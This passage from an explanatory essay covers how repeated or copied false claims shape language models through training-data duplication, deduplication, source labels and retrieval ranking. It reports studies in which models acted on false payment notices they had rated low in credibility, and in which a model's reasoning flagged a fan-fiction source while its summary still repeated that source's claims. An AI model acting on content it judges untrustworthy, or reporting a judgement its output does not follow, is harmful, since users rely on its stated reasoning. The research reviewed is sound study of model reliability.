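After choosing pages for a training corpus, developers must decide how many times the model will see each page and whether to label its source. Both decisions affect how firmly the model learns a copied error. Each copy of a claim adds training that makes the model more likely to repeat it, and ordinary training includes no check on whether forty articles drew on forty sources or one.

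### How often a model must see a fact to learn it

Models recall widely discussed subjects better than obscure ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the roughly 8,900 references they got back. The quality of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

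*P* is the number of parameters in the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, the formula explained 60 percent of the variation. But *S* measures a topic's popularity, not how often a model saw a particular reference, and popular topics differ from obscure ones in other ways.

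Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, controlled exposure by mixing invented biographies with web text and training models from scratch. When biographies made up 20 percent of the text, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none of them. A model of that size began to learn them only when they made up more than about 30 percent of the text.

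Their explanation is that a small model has limited room and gains more by using it for the patterns of ordinary web text until a fact becomes common enough to be worth storing. Whether the model learns a fact therefore depends on the fact's share of the corpus, and longer training hardly helps if that share is below the threshold. In one set of tests, the threshold fell with model size *M* roughly as 1/*M*^1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. This may be why GPT-2 didn't pick up "vegetative electron microscopy".

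Those biographies never contradicted one another, but in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared equally often with a right and a wrong solution. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned the right answer 59 percent of the probability shared between it and every wrong answer the errors could have produced. When all the wrong answers followed the same false rule, the right answer got 48.8 percent, so the model did not favor it.

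The models then preferred whichever rule was more common. When 60 percent of solutions followed the false rule, they preferred the wrong solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent they preferred it in 90 percent. Copies of a mistake agree with one another, so they resemble the kind of error that these models came to prefer. The comparison isn't exact, because a false rule covers many problems and a copied claim may concern a single fact. The models also slightly preferred the truth to one of Krestnikov's consistent false rules, and he couldn't explain why.

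The wording of the copies matters as well as their number. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that replies in German, and then asked it to answer as those chatbots. It scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, at most 6 percent after training on 300 identical copies of each description, and 17 percent after training on 300 paraphrases instead.

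*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model with 4 billion parameters. Repeating one statement could teach the model to recite a fact, but increasing the training from 24 steps to 192 didn't make it better at applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on varied questions and restatements narrowed the gap between reciting the fact and using it. A false claim may therefore affect a model's answers more when forty writers put it into their own words than when it is reprinted forty times.

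### What duplicate removal catches

The simplest method removes exact copies. Software computes a hash for each document, a short code that depends on every character, and keeps one document per hash. Changing a single date changes the hash, so this method misses most reprints.

For near-duplicates, developers commonly use a method called MinHash:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words.
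2. Define the similarity of two documents as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together: *J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.
3. Apply a hash function to all of a document's sequences and keep only the smallest result. The probability that two documents have the same smallest result is *J*, so the software can estimate their similarity without comparing the full texts.
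4. Repeat this with many hash functions and divide the results into *b* groups of *r*. Treat two documents as near-duplicates if all the results in at least one group match.

The chance of catching a pair is then:

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − *J*ʳ)ᵇ

Suppose that *r* is 8 and *b* is 14, and that an editor changes some widely spaced words in a 500-word article. Each changed word breaks the five sequences that contain it:

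| Change to the article | Similarity *J* | Chance that the software catches the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.98 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 words | 0.82 | 95% |
| 20 words | 0.66 | 42% |
| 40 words | 0.43 | 1.5% |
| Complete rewrite or translation | About 0 | About 0% |

Changing 40 words out of 500 is ordinary sub-editing, and a paraphrase changes far more. For example, someone might rewrite "The iron content of spinach was overstated tenfold because of a misplaced decimal point" as "A misplaced decimal point made spinach seem to contain ten times its real iron." The two sentences make nearly the same claim but share no five-word sequence. A translation usually shares only names and numbers with the original.

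A looser threshold would catch more edited copies, but it would also delete more documents that merely share standard wording, such as legal notices. Software can instead compare meanings, using lists of numbers like those in a retrieval index. This should find some paraphrases and translations. But a page repeating the spinach story and a page debunking it are about the same things, so the software might delete the debunking as a copy.

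Deduplication with MinHash can delete a correction and keep the error. If a newspaper corrects one wrong number in a 500-word article, the old and new versions have a similarity of 0.98, and the software will almost certainly keep only one of them. It may keep the old one unless the developer tells it to keep the later version. Comparing dates before deleting takes little computation, but a web crawl doesn't always record when a publisher changed a page.

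### One false claim in a training corpus

Suppose a false claim appears on one encyclopedia page, which the developer includes five times in the training data because encyclopedias are good sources. The claim also appears in 40 copies elsewhere. Thirty are near-duplicates of one another, such as reprints of a news agency story, and ten are paraphrases or translations. One web page corrects the claim, and the developer includes that page once.

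Before duplicate removal, the model would see the false claim 5 + 40 = 45 times. Removal reduces the 30 near-duplicates to one, which leaves 5 + 1 + 10 = 16 exposures. It doesn't affect the five uses of the encyclopedia page, because the developer adds those repetitions afterwards. The next table compares what else the developer could do:

| Treatment | Exposures to the false claim | Exposures to the correction | Ratio |
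|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1 | 45 to 1 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Also use the encyclopedia only once | 12 | 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Instead, use the correction five times | 16 | 5 | 3.2 to 1 |
| Do both | 12 | 5 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Instead, replace the encyclopedia page with a corrected version and use it five times | 11 | 6 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Also use the separate correction five times | 11 | 10 | 1.1 to 1 |

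In Krestnikov's experiments, the models usually preferred a consistent error at a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. If real facts behaved the same way, only the treatment in the last row would give the correction a reasonable chance. The numbers can't be applied directly to real facts because the models were tiny by current standards and the problems were mathematical. Still, 16 to 1 is far above the 4 to 1 ratio at which the models preferred the error 90 percent of the time, so removing near-duplicates alone is very unlikely to fix a widely copied claim.

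Lowering the encyclopedia's weight reduces exposures to this false claim the least, because most of the remaining exposures come from other sources. A true fact that appears only in the encyclopedia loses 80 percent of its exposures, while the false claim loses a quarter of its remaining 16 exposures. According to Gu and colleagues, a fact whose share of the corpus falls below the threshold may be lost almost completely, so a lower weight could remove many rare true facts and still leave the false claim in place.

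Repeating the correction works much better in the table, but someone has to know about the error first. The developer could then also delete the false pages, though finding all the paraphrases is hard. The correction should appear in several different wordings, because GPT-3 gained little from 300 identical descriptions. It should also state the right fact plainly, because a page that retells the myth for six paragraphs and rejects it in one sentence mostly reinforces the myth in the model.

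Correcting the encyclopedia page is the best single step because it changes five exposures at once. Often an editor has already fixed the live page, and the developer only needs a newer copy. It makes sense to check the most repeated sources first and download them again shortly before each training run.

Gu and colleagues also found that a model can learn more from a specialised collection if the developer discards part of it. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When a random 56 percent of them filled the same share of the corpus, it reached about 40 percent accuracy, because each remaining biography appeared more often and passed the threshold. A developer with limited room for an encyclopedia could likewise keep only the recently checked pages, instead of a random selection.

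### Teaching a model which sources to trust

A source label is text attached to a document that identifies where the document came from. With labels, a model could in principle learn which sites' pages are usually consistent with the rest of its training data, and then learn less from pages on other sites.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether this happens. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Their labels, or tags, were random six-character strings, so that nothing the model had learned earlier about real sources could influence the result.

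In the first stage, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases. They trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living, and on separate tagged statements saying who each alias was. Statements with one tag were always consistent with the answers, and statements with the other were always inconsistent with them. For example, if a statement with the first tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answer to the question about "xyz" was "queen".

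In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions. All the new statements were correct by the standard of the later test, so only the tag's history could affect the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the statement had come with the tag that had been reliable in the first stage, although it had predicted the words of both kinds of statement equally well during training.

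The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. It held across 20 repetitions with different random tags. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and the researchers reproduced it in Llama 2.

The second stage also included statements with a third tag that was new to the model. When asked for names, the model did better on these than on statements with the reliable tag, which doesn't fit a simple account of earned trust. The researchers couldn't explain this. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the unreliable tag more than to favour the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why the model did better with a new tag than with one that had a perfect record. When they trained on both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag, so the anomaly may depend on the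 order of training.

Berglund and colleagues used recognisable labels in a simpler experiment. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also contained unlabelled descriptions that agreed with one source or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 to describe the remaining 20 and counted how often it gave TechNews's version:

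| How often the unlabelled descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often GPT-3 followed TechNews on new chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 learned which source to follow from agreement alone. It followed the better source on 92 percent of the new questions, although that source was right only 75 percent of the time. This is sensible when nothing else is known about the two sources, but it means adopting nearly all of the better source's mistakes. The experiment measured only whether GPT-3 could recall a description. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

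### Training with web addresses

Web addresses are the obvious labels for real data because a crawl already records them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 percent of training. They left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

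Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with source labels. But the ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8, so a similar improvement is possible without labels. They also trained each model only once, so part of the difference could be chance.

The addresses had a larger effect when the researchers added them to the questions. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9 with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com in front of each question, 54.7 with no address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The model had learned some difference between the two kinds of site. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes during training also worked. This suggests that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, which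 fits the results with random tags.

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found a more limited benefit. Full web addresses raised the average on nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 without examples. Labels giving each page's educational quality score didn't help, and adding them to the addresses cancelled the gain. The team also couldn't reproduce the improvement Gao and colleagues reported, possibly because the data and test software differed. None of the nine tests was designed to measure truthfulness.

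*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) may explain why the examples mattered. In experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels did worse than models trained without them when the prompt was short, and better on some tasks when it was long. A model that has relied on labels seems to need more text to infer what kind of document it has been given. This is a practical drawback because people often ask chatbots short questions.

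The work on web addresses measures accuracy only by scores on general tests. A higher score doesn't show that the model learned fewer false claims from poor sites. To show that, researchers would have to know which false claims were on which sites and then ask the model about them.

### When the trusted source is wrong

If a model learns more from sources with a good record, it should pick up fewer errors from poor sources, but it may also pick up more from good ones, because a source's label has the same effect whether or not a particular statement is true. No published experiment appears to have measured this increase directly, by planting the same error in a trusted source with and without its label, though several have come close.

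The nearest experiment is a variation by Krasheninnikov and colleagues with imperfect tags. Statements with the good tag were right 95 percent of the time, and those with the bad tag 5 percent. The model took up the good tag's wrong statements more than the bad tag's right ones, even though its training questions about the same aliases contradicted the wrong statements. The experiment compared only the two tags, so it doesn't show whether the model would have taken up the wrong statements less without tags.

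In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on conflicting claims about invented people. The model preferred the version in newspaper style to the one in the style of a novel 64 percent of the time, and to the one in social media style 61 percent of the time. The researchers then added names of invented newspapers to the beginning of the texts. The more often one group of newspapers had agreed with other texts, the more the model preferred that group's claims about people it had no other information on.

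The claims were arbitrary, so a false one would presumably have gained as much as a true one. Li and colleagues were also able to reverse the preference for newspaper style by making novels agree with other texts more often. A model could therefore treat a group of journals that copy one another as reliable, much as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust could with websites that copy one another.

Ordinary training may already produce some of this trust without added labels, since many pages name their publisher. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) used news stories with different brands to test models that read both images and text. When judging credibility, the models gave the brand about 1.8 times as much weight as the quality of the story's sourcing. They rated a story with anonymous sources and sensational wording as credible if it came from a respected brand. This shows a bias in how trained models judge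 stories, but it may not mean that models learn more from those brands during training.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why training might encourage models to track reliability. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that has seen one false statement can therefore predict the next statement better by treating it as more likely to be false. But these labels generally record whether the article itself presents an event as not having happened, so they provide little evidence about articles that are wrong.

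There is also evidence that a source's reputation matters less than repetition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually adopted plausible false facts and defended them when challenged. The documents' apparent credibility made little difference; it mattered more that they were consistent and stated the claim directly. But credibility may have added little because so many documents already agreed, and reputation could matter more for a claim that appears in only a dozen training documents.

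Whether source labels reduce the total number of errors a model learns depends on where the errors are. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 false claims, 900 on poor sites and 100 in trusted publications, and a model trained without labels learns a fifth of each group, or 200 in all. If labels halve the number learned from poor sites and double the number learned from trusted publications, the model learns 90 + 40 = 130 false claims. The total falls, but the share from trusted publications rises from 10 percent to 31 percent.

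Now suppose a filter has already removed most of the poor sites, so that a different set of 1,000 false claims is split evenly between the two groups. The same labels raise the total from 200 to 250 (50 + 200). These figures are invented, and labels would also help the model learn the true statements in trusted publications, which far outnumber the false ones. But a developer who filters heavily should expect labels to offer less protection and carry more risk.

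A direct test would be affordable for anyone who already trains small models. Researchers could invent a few hundred false claims, assign each at random to pages on a trusted site or a low-quality one, and put a correction to each claim elsewhere in the corpus. They would then train two models on the same text, one with source labels and one without, and ask both about every claim. The models should have at least a billion parameters, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little effect in smaller ones. If the labelled model repeated more of the trusted site's false claims, the researchers could weigh that increase against the reduction in false claims learned from the low-quality site.

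## Weighing sources when answering from retrieved documents

A system that answers from retrieved documents has an advantage over a training run because each passage still has its web address, date and publisher attached. The system could use these details to work out which passages share an origin. In tests, however, models often favour a passage because of the name on it or because the same statement appears twice.

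### One question from search to answer

Suppose a water company announces in a press release that nitrate in a local river has fallen by 40 percent. Four newspapers report in their own words that it fell by that much last year. The environmental regulator publishes monthly measurements of the same river, and their yearly average fell by only 10 percent. Someone then asks an AI system how much nitrate fell last year.

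The search first scores each passage by how closely it matches the question. A ranker may then multiply this score by a reliability score for the source, as one of the 2026 systems described earlier does. With invented but plausible numbers, the result is:

| Passage | Match with the question | Reliability of the source | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper A | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Newspaper B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
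| Newspaper C | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Newspaper D | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Regulator's dataset | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The regulator has the highest reliability score, but its dataset still ranks last because a table of measurements matches a question less closely than a sentence that answers it. If the system gives the model only the top four passages, the dataset is left out. It would have ranked second if only one newspaper had covered the story. Repeated coverage has therefore affected the answer by filling the available places before the model reads anything.

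Systems that run their own follow-up searches have a similar weakness. In *DRNOISE* (2026), four research agents did well until researchers added one plausible document that directly stated a wrong answer. Their accuracy then fell by 66 to 88 percentage points, although the accurate records were still available. A newspaper sentence has the same advantage over the regulator's table because it gives an answer directly, without anyone having to average the figures.

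If the system passes five passages to the model, four will support 40 percent and one will support 10 percent. The model's answer then depends on how it weighs the regulator's name against the number of newspapers.

### Which sources models favour

Early research on conflicting passages examined the text but not who had published it. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested models by giving them a question with one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and counting how often their answers agreed with each paragraph. Models mostly followed the paragraph that was more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, made little difference. Whether a model said it found a paragraph convincing also poorly predicted which paragraph its answers followed.

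In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of the source itself on 13 models with downloadable weights. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and were presented as plain tables to rule out the influence of writing style. The researchers also invented the sources, which were newspapers, government agencies, social media users and named individuals, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones.

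Each model chose between answers A and B, first without sources and then with them. The preference for A's source is the change in the probability of choosing A:

preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model chooses A half the time without sources, and 62 percent of the time when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders because models tend to favour a particular position.

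Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a statement with any source over one marked as having none, and they also favoured newspapers with higher circulations and users with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although nothing in the prompt showed which answer was right.

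This order would help with the river question because the regulator would outrank each newspaper. But it depends on the source named in a document, and anyone can put a false name there. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing confirms that the message came from that source.

For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) took 3,855 real news events from a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same story, and had models choose one article for each event. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes strengthened the bias.

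Some of these preferences are sensible. In Khan and colleagues' tests, models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when it was about medicine and 19 percent when it was about computer vision. Other preferences depend on how the source's name is written. One small model preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53 percent when given the organisation's handle on X. Models could therefore favour an impostor whose name looks right over a genuine source with an unfamiliar name.

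Newer models have similar preferences in live search. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. They examined pairs of results where one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model chose exactly one of the two. Models chose the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time when it came from a site they favoured and the better item came from a site they avoided, compared with 2 percent when the sites were reversed. Hiding the sites' names weakened the preference. The models were choosing items to recommend, so these percentages may not apply to factual claims.

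### Repetition within a prompt

Schuster and colleagues next put one government statement against a claim from social media, which was usually the weakest kind of source, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference compared with a single appearance |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
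| In one table that named both users | 6.2 points |
| In two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

In the first and third conditions, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the second, they stayed with the government's. Printing the same user's table twice had about five times the effect of naming a second user, even though only a second user could add new evidence.

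The researchers prompted the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources.

Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training minimised:

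loss = 0.2 × *D*(original, single ‖ copy, single) + 0.8 × *D*(original, single ‖ copy, repeated)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. The first term keeps the copy's ordinary source preferences close to the original's, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals, so the model learned something more general than a rule about those kinds of source. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model reading long web pages.

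*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that redundant paraphrases and document order can change a model's answers, though larger models tend to be less affected. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, in which research agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly.

Metales and colleagues, whose work on copied news appeared earlier, also tested the effect of telling a model about the copying. They showed four models false claims about invented people, each supported by one news report or by three identical reprints under different outlets' names. A third version included a note that all the reports were reprints of a single agency story.

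| Model | False claims accepted, one report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note had little effect on the two smaller models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Three reprints of a report provide the same evidence as the report alone, so the model's acceptance rate should have returned to about 64 percent. Instead, it fell to zero, and the model also stopped accepting true claims about invented people. It had treated the note as a warning about the claim, but the note only described how many sources there were.

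Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims when all three reprints came from one outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of different outlets named. The outlets' identities mattered less, since labelling the reprints as coming from Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC didn't raise acceptance for any of the four models.

### Rating a source as unreliable and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured whether models act on their own judgements of sources. SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy. The researchers had GPT-4o write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fan fiction, 4chan and unattributed rants. Each document came with a matching web address, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.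 There were three tasks:

1. The only document that answers a question is unreliable, so the model should decline to answer.
2. A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different answers, and the model should follow the reliable one.
3. The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, and should leave out facts found only in the unreliable one.

The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the combinations of sources. GPT-4o answers directly, while the other three are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

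| Task | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declining to answer | 99–100% | 96–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| 2. Resolving a contradiction | 10–34% | 1–7% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| 3. Writing a summary | 20–79% | 24–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

Reasoning clearly helped only on the contradiction task. On the other two tasks, most of the advantage that Ahdritz and Kleiman report for reasoning models came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the summaries, o3 did worse than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources.

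All the models could identify the better sources when prompted separately. In the intermediate steps for one summary, Gemini labeled a fan fiction page as creative writing that needed caution, but the finished summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The first task is the most worrying for retrieval because a search on an obscure question often finds only one page with an answer. A lack of other sources also helped bixonimania spread. The models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and some models' output occasionally suggested that the subjects might be fictional.

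Newer models have since shown the same gap between rating a message's credibility and acting on that rating. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, gave five models 196 false notices, such as requests for payment, along with simulated tools for acting on them. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The models still acted on 27 to 99 percent of the notices they had rated 3 or lower. When the models were not asked for a rating, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

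Models can also recognize that sources share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several publications. Given a report from STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, GPT-5.5 correctly identified which of two other papers came from a separate trial all ten times. But when the researchers added a later analysis of STRIVE and asked for an overall judgement, the model counted that analysis as independent confirmation all five times. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment.

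Krishna and colleagues then told GPT-5.5 to combine reports by trial before judging. In two further medical examples, this reduced the error from four times in five to none, and the model still gave credit to separate trials. The experiment repeated the same few questions, so it shows that the instruction can work but not how often it would.

### What current models do with information about dependence

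*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) compared 13 models on invented disputes between sources with different records of accuracy. GPT-6 Sol always identified the source with the better record and always changed sides when the researchers swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5 percent of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices.

Sensitivity to shared origins followed a different pattern. Changing whether reports came from independent observations shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that handles track records well will also notice when reports share an origin.

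The best recent models can combine related reports correctly when the prompt includes all the necessary numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely those from each source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighed three identical reports from one source as if they were 2.9 separate reports.

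Search results don't come with these numbers. The four newspaper articles about the river don't mention that they share a press release, so a person or a program has to find that out first.

### Grokipedia and the Pravda network

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI, shows how hidden dependence between sources reaches the answers people get. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What Did Elon Change?*, compared it with Wikipedia and found that much of its text was highly derivative of Wikipedia's articles. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors class as unreliable or have blacklisted, and it included dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars.

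When Grokipedia repeats a Wikipedia statement, a search may return both pages, which look like two encyclopedias in agreement. When Grokipedia adds a statement from a weak source, its encyclopedic style and web address may make the statement look better supported than it is.

In January 2026, the Guardian reported that GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times when Guardian reporters asked it just over a dozen questions, on subjects such as Iranian institutions and the historian Richard Evans. The model didn't cite Grokipedia when asked about some widely publicised falsehoods. So few questions, chosen by journalists, can't show how often ordinary users get answers based on Grokipedia.

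The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. In 2025 the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found about 1,900 links to the network on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A reader or program that checks the references on these pages may mistake one of the network's sites for a local news outlet.

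Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers and linked directly to the network's articles in 56 of them. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots in a study published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

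The results differ partly because some of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. That makes NewsGuard's result closer to a stress test than to an estimate of what most users see. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to the network appeared mainly where reputable sources had published little. They attribute this to gaps in the available information and doubt that the network has succeeded in manipulating the models.

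Their explanation fits the first task of the SMeL Test, where models repeated an unreliable document because nothing else answered the question. The network can still do harm, since anyone who publishes huge numbers of articles will sometimes be the first to answer a question. A retrieval system can easily block the network's known addresses, but that won't block a Wikipedia page or newspaper article that repeats one of the network's claims.

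### Grouping passages by their first source

A system can reduce these problems by working out where the passages come from before the model weighs them:

1. Retrieve more passages than the model will read, such as 30 instead of five. Run a second search for original records, including datasets, laws, court documents and trial registrations.
2. For each passage, record whom it credits for the claim. Useful signs are links, news agency credits, names of spokespeople, trial numbers and dataset titles.
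3. Group the passages that lead to the same first source. Use shared wording, names, numbers and quotations when a passage gives no credit. If the origin is still unknown, label it as unknown and don't count the passage as an independent source.
4. Fetch the first source and check that it contains the claim, with the same date, place and conditions.
5. Check its status when the user asks the question. A journal may have retracted the paper since the system indexed it, or an agency may have revised the dataset.
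6. Count the groups. Give the model one passage from each, with a list of the publications that repeated it, and keep any new facts that a later publication added.
7. Word the answer so that the user can see what it rests on, including any disagreement and any source that the system couldn't open.

Schuster and colleagues found that naming two users above one table had a much smaller effect than showing the table twice. This supports the format in step 6, because a list of republishers should influence the model less than their full articles would.

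Metales and colleagues tested something close to steps 3 and 6. In a simulated news stream, they gave four models one report from each group of detected copies instead of all the reports. This reduced the share of copied lies the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average.

They also inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and grouped the articles by shared names and numbers as well as wording. Before grouping, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims, depending on how the claims had been copied. Grouping reduced this to 9 percent for plain copies, 14 percent for rewrites by a language model and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. It also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

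### Four newspaper reports and one dataset

For the question about nitrate in the river, the second search, for monthly measurements, finds the regulator's dataset, which the system now includes whatever its score. Two of the newspaper articles quote the same company director, and a third links to the press release. The fourth gives no source but includes the same quotation, so the system groups all four together.

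| What the system counts | Support for 40 percent | Support for 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The top four passages | 4 | 0 |
| All five passages | 4 | 1 |
| First sources | 1 | 1 |

For the last row, the system should fetch the press release rather than choose an answer at random. The release shows that the company compared its own samples from last December with those from the December before. The newspapers had left out the month, much as papers citing the 1980 letter on addiction left out that the patients were in hospital.

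The dataset also covers the narrower claim. The regulator's December reading fell from 6.0 to 3.6 milligrams per litre, which matches the company's 40 percent, while the yearly average fell from 5.0 to 4.5, or 10 percent. The company's figure was accurate for the month it measured, but the newspapers' version was wrong.

A good answer would be: "Average nitrate fell by about 10 percent last year, according to the regulator's monthly measurements. The water company's figure of 40 percent is for December compared with the previous December, and the regulator's readings for those two months match it." The answer should also mention if the regulator has marked recent readings as provisional. Beginning with "Most sources report a fall of 40 percent" would mislead readers about the river, even though most of the retrieved documents give that figure.

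Suppose instead that the company had taken its 40 percent from the regulator's December readings. All five passages would come from one dataset, and their agreement about December would add no support. The system could detect this only by tracing the press release's figure to its source, so fetching the first document that several articles share isn't always enough.

### What grouping costs

Tracing passages to their original sources takes time and money. If 30 passages lead to eight original sources, fetching each source and checking its status requires 16 more requests before the user gets an answer. A system can do some of this when it builds the index, by storing the original source beside each passage, but it has to repeat the status check later. Some sources will also be behind paywalls or no longer online. The full procedure is best reserved for questions where an error would matter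 or the passages disagree.

Grouping can also discard real evidence. Three reporters who cover the same press conference share a source, but one may have interviewed a witness as well. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, each report was right 65 percent of the time. The value of three agreeing reports from one source depended on how closely their errors were correlated:

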